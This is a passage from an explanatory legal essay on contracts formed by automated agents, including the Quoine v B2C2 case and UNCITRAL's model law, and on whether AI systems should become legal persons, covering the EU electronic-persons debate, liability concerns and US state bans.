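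A rule that looked only at messages would instead make the contract valid, because the program sent an offer and the buyer sent an acceptance. Sartor admits that the two approaches agree in the vast majority of cases, but he objects to the simpler rule because nobody can list in advance every form of behaviour that shows a given intention. People could exploit the gaps by tricking a program into sending words that look like an offer. For example, a program asked to forward a sentence that happens to be an offer to sell has no intention of selling anything. Sartor would find no contract if the recipient knew or should have known this.

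He also asks who decided each part of the contract. If the user fixed the price and the program chose the goods, a court that suspects deceit should ask whether someone deceived the user about the price or the program about the goods.

The ring is not the best example for Sartor's view, because a human also made the mistake. A court could say that the expert misclassified the ring and the buyer noticed, without discussing the program's beliefs. Those beliefs would matter more if the program had examined the photograph itself and mistaken the gold for a coating. Then no human would have held a false belief about the ring, and a court that considered only human beliefs would find no mistake.

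### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, considered automated sales of cryptocurrency in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). On 19 April 2017, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 made thirteen sales of ether for bitcoin on Quoine's exchange. It sold at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether.

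The trouble had started six days earlier, when Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which placed most of the orders that kept the market going. The program could no longer receive prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders for this pair of currencies. As the remaining orders ran out, the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as potentially unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Meanwhile, B2C2's program had too few orders from which to calculate a price, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin that Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had written into it.

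Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the two buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. Under Singapore law, this argument depended on what B2C2 knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place.

Four of the five judges looked to the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so what the program did could be traced to his choices. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit this. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades, so that a programmer who later learned of a mistake and let the program run could not rely on his earlier ignorance.

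The court found that Boonen had no such knowledge. He had added the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and had reduced it from 50 bitcoin to 10. The majority also held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. The trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

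Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The answer seemed obvious to him, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since this would not have harmed anyone who had acquired the bitcoin in the meantime.

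The majority found it artificial to imagine a human reviewing the trades, because the parties had chosen a system without one. This is a good reason to hold traders to ordinary losses, but a less convincing reason to hold them to a price 250 times the market rate, which neither side had expected anyone to pay. However, Mance's test makes automated trades less certain, because a court must decide afterwards which prices were so strange that they could only be errors.

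If a program bought the gold ring, the majority would ask whether its programmer had designed it to exploit sellers' mistakes. Mance would ask whether a reasonable buyer who knew the price and had seen the photograph would have recognised an error. Sartor would instead ask whether the program itself recognised the mistake or should have done so.

Suppose the program had learned by itself to look for gold that sellers had listed as silver. Its programmer might never have thought of this, so the majority's test could leave the seller without a remedy, while the other two tests would not. But the majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own". Many programs built on language models give different answers to the same input, and no programmer has chosen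 the prices they will offer.

### What statutes settle

Legislators have mostly addressed the easier question of whether a contract can be valid if no human reviewed it. The American E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act does not define when an action is attributable. Under Article 12 of the 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts, a contract likewise does not need human review to be valid.

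UCITA, a model American statute on software contracts, went further. Sartor reports that it binds people to the operations of an electronic agent they have chosen to use, even if no individual knew of those operations. This comes close to treating the program as a mere tool. But UCITA was controversial, and only two states had adopted it when Sartor wrote.

The drafters of the UN convention considered comparing computer programs to sales agents but rejected the comparison. In their view, the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for every message it generates. Sartor agrees that not every rule about sales agents can apply to programs, but gives an example in which the comparison helps. A program moves to a computer in a financial market and trades shares there without contacting its user. Under Italian law, a contract is complete when the acceptance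 reaches the person who made the offer. If the program were only a means of communication, it could not resell shares it had just bought until the seller's acceptance had reached the user or the user's own computer. If it acts as a representative, the contract is complete once the acceptance reaches the program.

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can use as a basis for their own statutes. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes the actions of an automated system to the person who uses the system to carry them out. The other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A jeweller who had trusted an expert's database could use this rule against a buyer who had read "solid gold 18 K" in the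 photograph, without the court having to attribute a belief to the program.

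## Whether artificial agents should be legal persons

The café's program can commit its owner to a purchase even though it has no property or debts of its own. Sartor explains this by separating three abilities: holding rights and duties, creating them for oneself by acting, and creating them for someone else. A legal person has the first two abilities, but the third usually depends on the other person's consent. Your neighbour, for example, is a legal person but cannot order coffee at your expense without your consent.

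Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, complains that scholars and policy makers often confuse legal agents with legal persons. The fact that programs make contracts for others is not enough reason to make them legal persons. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sorts the possible reasons for legal personhood into instrumental ones, such as making it easier to hold someone accountable, and inherent ones, based on the machine's moral worth.

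### A program with its own money

Sartor's model is instrumental. Suppose a trader gives a program a fund of 10,000 euros and lets it buy and resell goods in its own name. The other parties know how much is in the fund, but not who the trader is. The program then runs up debts of 15,000 euros. If the program's assets are only partly separate from the trader's, the creditors first take the 10,000 euros and may then look for the trader and claim the other 5,000. If the separation is complete, they get only what is in the fund, and the trader can lose no more than the original 10,000. Sartor regards the program as a full legal person only if the separation is complete.

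Some scholars find a precedent in Roman law, where a master could let a slave manage a sum of money called a *peculium*. Pagallo describes it as a kind of "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman agrees that a legal system could create something similar today, but doubts that long-discarded slave law is the best argument for doing so.

Sartor saw three difficulties with full legal personality. A program has no fixed location, so a creditor would not know where to sue it. It can vanish, split into modules or multiply into identical copies, which makes it hard to tell which copy owes the money. And a user could empty the program's fund, for example through a sham sale to the program, and leave the creditors with a bankrupt debtor. Legislators could solve part of this by treating the address of the program's bank as its residence, and by attributing to the program whatever carries its digital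 signature.

Sartor thought legal personality for programs was unnecessary because a company can serve the same purpose. A trader could set up a company with 10,000 euros of capital and have the program trade in the company's name. The company has an address, creditors can sue it, and its owner normally loses no more than the capital. The law already has remedies against owners who loot their companies. Sartor added that an online marketplace could give programs rights and duties under its own rules. Courts would not enforce these against a program, but its user could agree by contract to pay a penalty whenever the program broke a rule.

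### Dependent and independent persons

Chopra and White concluded in 2004 that contracts alone did not justify giving artificial agents legal personality. In the last chapter of their 2011 book, they consider more broadly whether such agents should be legal persons. They distinguish dependent persons, such as young children and companies, who can exercise some or all of their rights only through someone else, from independent persons, such as competent adults, who can act alone. In the book's introduction, they conclude that artificial agents could in principle meet the conditions for either status "in the right circumstances".

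*Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)* (Chopra, 2013) reproduces the conclusion of a book, which suggests that people might first accept artificial agents as legal persons for expedience, while independent personality and full moral standing would have to wait until agents had more sophisticated abilities. Whether granting personhood for expedience is worthwhile depends on whether users can afford to give programs enough capital, whether the programs need insurance, and how much lawsuits involving them would cost. Legislators might also need a register of programs, partly because a swarm of communicating copies could count as one entity or as many.

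Chopra and White answered several philosophical objections in 2004. One was that nobody can punish a program, to which they replied that nobody can imprison a company either, and that one can imagine programs that change their behaviour under threat of a penalty. Another was that programs are not conscious. They replied that the law has never used consciousness as its test, since it denied personality to slaves, who were fully conscious, and grants it to ships. They also argued that if programs must be the property of their makers, so must a human whom scientists had built from DNA.

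These replies show that a legal system could make a program a legal person, but they are less useful for deciding whether it should. Slave-owning societies ignored consciousness when deciding who was a legal person, but that is hardly a reason to ignore it now.

The law blog *Concurring Opinions* held an online symposium on Chopra and White's book in February 2012. During the symposium, Chopra complained that most respondents had focused on the "sexier" argument about personality, and that nobody had yet addressed the more modest proposals to treat programs as legal agents and to attribute their knowledge to their users. He feared that readers would think the book advocated personhood, when he and White wanted to try legal agency first because it could achieve the same results in contract law. The critics were not entirely to blame for the misunderstanding, since the publisher itself describes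 the book as "arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent".

Some contributors to the symposium discussed the book's modest proposals. According to *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents* (Chopra, 2012), Deborah DeMott, an expert on agency law, doubted that agency law fits programs exactly, and Andrea Matwyshyn examined the chapter on contracts in detail. Kerr found the book too dependent on old legal categories. *Complex Systems and Law* extended the book's comparison of artificial agents with companies to nations, mobs and markets. It also pointed out that the law holds a whole person accountable, rather than a part of the brain such as the amygdala, although nobody knows how a brain produces a decision.

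### Electronic persons in the European Union

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which asked the European Commission to consider the implications of "all possible legal solutions" when assessing the impact of a future law on robots. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) quotes the passage proposing one of these solutions. Robots would eventually get a legal status of their own, and the most advanced of them, if no others, could become "electronic persons" that had to pay for the damage they caused. The resolution also asked the Commission to consider applying electronic personality where robots made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with third parties.

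The resolution did not make any robot a person or bind the Commission. The same list also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Parliament's suggested definition of a smart robot also required at least a minor physical support, so the café's program might not have qualified. Even so, the phrase "electronic persons" attracted most of the attention. Pagallo, in *Apples, oranges, robots*, argued that the resolution had made a three-decade debate ideological.

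Novelli, Floridi and Sartor report in *AI as Legal Persons* that 156 experts from 14 countries opposed legal personhood for robots in a 2018 open letter. The signatories rejected the premise that victims would be unable to prove who was liable, which they attributed to an exaggerated view of what robots could do. They also argued that robots would acquire human rights if they were persons in the way humans are, and would still need humans to represent and direct them if they were persons in the way companies are.

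The Commission's expert group on liability also wanted responsibility to stay with people and companies. It recommended liability without fault for high-risk systems, compulsory insurance for some of them, and a duty to keep logs. The burden of proof would shift to the operator if logs were missing. In October 2020, Parliament stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. The laws that followed, including the directive on defective products, treat AI systems as products.

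Novelli and colleagues expect legal personhood for artificial agents to remain largely inactive in EU policy for some years, citing these laws and the apparent lack of major technological change in the near future. The laws are the stronger reason, since companies have already begun to let AI agents buy and negotiate for them.

### Liability shields

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in detail against electronic personhood in the 2017 special issue of *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person and give it some rights and duties without others. They judge the idea by whether it serves the people whom the law already recognises, and fear that it would instead serve companies that want to avoid paying for harm. Such a company could leave its riskiest work to a robot, and the victims would have a claim against a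 machine with no money.

Their main precedent is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The council ran up debts and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not sue it in an English court. They could not recover the money from the member states either, because their contracts were with the council alone. The United Nations does have money, and it has been able to bring international claims since the 1940s, but there is still no reliable procedure for suing it. Courts can hold a company's owners personally liable, but they rarely do, and a robot might outlive any human who had directed it.

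A defender of electronic personhood can answer that the Tin Council's creditors lost their money because nobody had settled in advance who would pay. A statute could settle this by requiring a minimum fund and insurance, or by leaving the user liable for whatever the program cannot pay, as in Sartor's partial separation. But if the user must pay anyway, it is unclear what the program's legal personality adds.

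Legal personhood could help when nobody can find the user. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) starts from the problem that a software agent may operate so far from the person behind it that a victim cannot connect the two. It proposes stretching existing law in the short term, combining limited personhood with liability without fault in the middle term, and leaving full personhood to the long term. If a registered program had its own insured fund, the roaster whose website crashed could claim against it without knowing about the café. This is the best practical argument for electronic personhood, but a legislature could get much the same result by requiring insurance for the program and letting victims claim directly from the insurer, as many countries do for cars.

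Other authors rely on the fact that legal personality is divisible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, treats it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and assign as needed. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) argues for limited legal personhood as a functional instrument, because existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute some acts of autonomous systems to developers, operators or users. Dividing personality makes the proposal more flexible, but the victim's compensation still depends on the fund or the insurance.

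Two other papers in the 2017 issue differed on whether machines could bear responsibility. Jaap Hage argued that people attribute responsibility to agents rather than discover it in them, so they could attribute it to autonomous machines as well as to humans. The remaining question, in his view, is whether doing so would be useful. Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec agreed that a legislature could write such a rule, but expected it to remain "law in books". They argued that people judge responsibility using the everyday psychology they apply to each other, and that machines are not yet real agents in those terms.

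The two positions are compatible, since Hage describes what is possible and Brożek and Jakubiec predict what people would accept. Their prediction is consistent with Sartor's example of a chess champion who treats the computer as wanting the rook, because predicting a machine's moves is different from blaming it for them. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* rejected the idea that a chatbot could be responsible for its own actions, which supports their prediction, although a single small claim is weak evidence of what people in general would accept.

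The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, reopened the question in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI, without proposing any reform. It described legal personality for AI systems as a potentially radical option and thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify it. It still considered the option worth discussing now, because AI was developing so fast and because it was concerned about harm for which no human or company would be liable.

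Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He would rather require traceable code, human oversight and financial security against harm. One of the options he lists for the future would let programs act for humans in limited fields such as trading, but never in their own name. Chopra and White had earlier proposed a similar approach for contracts.

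### The agent's own interests

A program might also deserve rights for its own sake, whatever the effect on trade or compensation. Sartor set this possibility aside. Solum had considered it in 1992, imagining an AI that claimed constitutional rights such as freedom of speech and protection from forced labour. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, Solum was uneasy about refusing such a claim because the refusal resembled the reasoning of American slave owners, but he finally rejected the comparison.

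Chopra and White wrote that in a future society where artificial agents held a great deal of power, denying them legal personality would at best be "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us". But power is not a reason to protect something for its own sake. Large companies are powerful, yet hardly anyone thinks that dissolving one wrongs the company itself.

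Their reply about consciousness does not apply here either. A company can be a useful legal person without feeling anything, but if the aim is to protect a program from harm, it matters whether anything can be good or bad for the program. Kurki therefore distinguishes an AI that is valuable for its own sake from one that merely administers a human project. The program with its own fund is the second kind, and its rights exist to benefit the people who use it and trade with it.

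Chesterman finds no evidence that any AI system is conscious. He would withhold personality until a machine "demonstrably experiences the world", feels obligation and can explain why it acts. He also states that machines only simulate a response and do not suffer. His argument cannot support that claim, because he concedes that humans do not understand consciousness even in themselves. It is therefore unclear what would count as a demonstration, and a machine that did have experiences might be unable to prove it.

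Courts have been reluctant to grant legal personhood even to animals, for which the evidence of experience is much stronger than for AI systems. *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future* (2025) describes the refusal of New York's highest court in 2021–22, over two dissents, to recognise an elephant named Happy as a legal person. In an earlier case about chimpanzees, a New York court had reasoned that rights presuppose duties. As Chesterman notes, critics replied that infants are persons despite having no such duties. A program that can follow rules and pay debts might meet the court's condition more easily than a chimpanzee, which suggests that the ability to bear duties is a poor guide to who needs protection.

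In 2025, Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard compared three ways the law could classify future AI systems. A system could remain an object, or it could become a fictional person, like a company, with rights that the state may limit or withdraw. It could also have a legal identity, like a human being, with rights that the state may not take away, such as due process and freedom from slavery. The three writers considered object status adequate for the systems of 2025, and thought fictional personhood would solve some problems but create others. They tentatively favoured legal identity for some advanced future systems.

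Their distinction helps explain why the two kinds of argument lead to different laws. A legislature should be free to change a program's rights or close its fund if the purpose of legal personhood is to pay creditors, but that freedom would defeat the purpose of protecting the program.

### Why the debate widens and narrows

Novelli and colleagues relate the history of the debate to two views of legal personality. On what they call the singularist view, anything that can hold a single right or duty is a legal person. On the cluster view, a legal person needs a large set of rights and duties, modelled on those of an adult human. They argue that people discuss whether AI should have a broad set of rights when they are optimistic about it, and turn to narrow rights, like those that protect animals, when optimism fades.

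Their own account of recent years does not fit this pattern very well. AI has advanced and publications on the subject have multiplied since 2017, yet they find growing pessimism about broad personality. They attribute much of the change to politics. For example, citations of Solum's 1992 article roughly doubled after 2018, following the European resolution, and many of the new papers criticised actual proposals.

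They doubt that courts will make AI systems legal persons on their own initiative. They cite Nadia Banteka's study of American cases, in which the most common condition for recognising an artificial entity as a person was a basis in statute (45%), followed by the capacity to sue and be sued (15%). The second condition is circular, since an entity can normally sue only if it is already a legal person.

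Some American legislatures have acted to prevent AI from being recognised as a legal person. In 2022 Idaho became the first state to rule out personhood for artificial intelligence, along with animals, the environment and inanimate objects. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for such things. North Dakota considered a similar ban, but its legislature replaced it with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would bar personhood for AI systems and also declare them non-sentient.

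Liebman objects that these laws conflict with the leading theories of legal personality, under which a legislature can make almost anything a person. A legislature can also refuse to make something a person, so the conflict does not make the laws invalid. But the laws do not distinguish between the two kinds of reason for personality. Idaho's ban, for example, applies equally to a trading program with an insured fund and to a machine that can suffer.

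The bans also do not apply to companies. In an article that Liebman cites, Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the legal personality of companies that an AI system runs. Novelli and colleagues mention proposals to use a company's operating agreement to make a program's decisions count as acts of the company. Sartor's trader could therefore still set up a company in Idaho, put 10,000 euros into it and let a program do the trading.
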